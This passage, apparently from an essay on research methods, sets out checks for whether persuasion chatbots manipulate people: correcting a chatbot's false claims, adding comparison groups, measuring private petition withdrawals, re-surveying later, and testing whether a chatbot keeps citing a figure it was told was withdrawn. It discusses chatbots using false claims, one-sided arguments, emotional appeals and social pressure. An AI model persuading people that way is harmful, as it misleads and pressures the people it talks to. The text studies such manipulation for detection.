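| Correct the chatbot's false claims | Support falls when the claims turn out to be wrong | Trickery |
| Measure what people do as well as what they believe | People act without thinking they should | Pressure |
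| Ask again later | The effect disappears once the feeling or the awkwardness has passed | Trickery through a passing feeling, and pressure |

A fall in support after the disclosure doesn't by itself show manipulation, because the resident may discount even the chatbot's good arguments once she learns that the mayor's office was behind it. Researchers should make the same disclosure to people who had a balanced and accurate conversation. If support then falls by 4 percentage points among people who had the one-sided conversation and by 3 points among those who had the balanced one, most of the 4-point drop is a reaction to the disclosure itself.

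A test that uses counterarguments also needs a comparison group, because a new argument can change someone's mind even if nobody has misled her. This group could hear both sides from the start. If the resident's support falls after she hears the missing arguments but stays higher than the group's, the first conversation had an effect that those arguments didn't remove.

In the conspiracy experiments, the corrections came with a warning. To separate the effects of the two, researchers could give everyone the same warning, then correct an important claim for some people and a trivial one for others.

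Measuring behaviour can reveal pressure only if people are free to act against their stated opinion. The policy experiments at Google DeepMind couldn't reveal it because the petition always matched the view the person had just given. Researchers could instead offer everyone the same petition and let them withdraw their signature privately the next day. People who signed only because refusing felt awkward could then remove their names without having to tell the chatbot.

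Asking people again later is the hardest check to interpret, because they can forget good arguments and remember false ones. It is more informative to compare people who saw an emotional appeal with people who saw arguments. If the appeal's effect is gone after a week but most of the arguments' effect remains, the appeal probably worked through a passing mood. If both effects have faded equally, researchers learn little about either from the delay.

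On Klenk's account, manipulation requires carelessness about reasons, which none of these checks tests for. Such carelessness depends on how the persuader chooses what to say, so researchers would have to test the chatbot itself. They could give it a striking figure about traffic and, in a random half of the conversations, add that the city has withdrawn the figure as wrong. If the chatbot used the figure just as often in those conversations as in the others, it would be choosing its claims for their effect, whether or not they were true.
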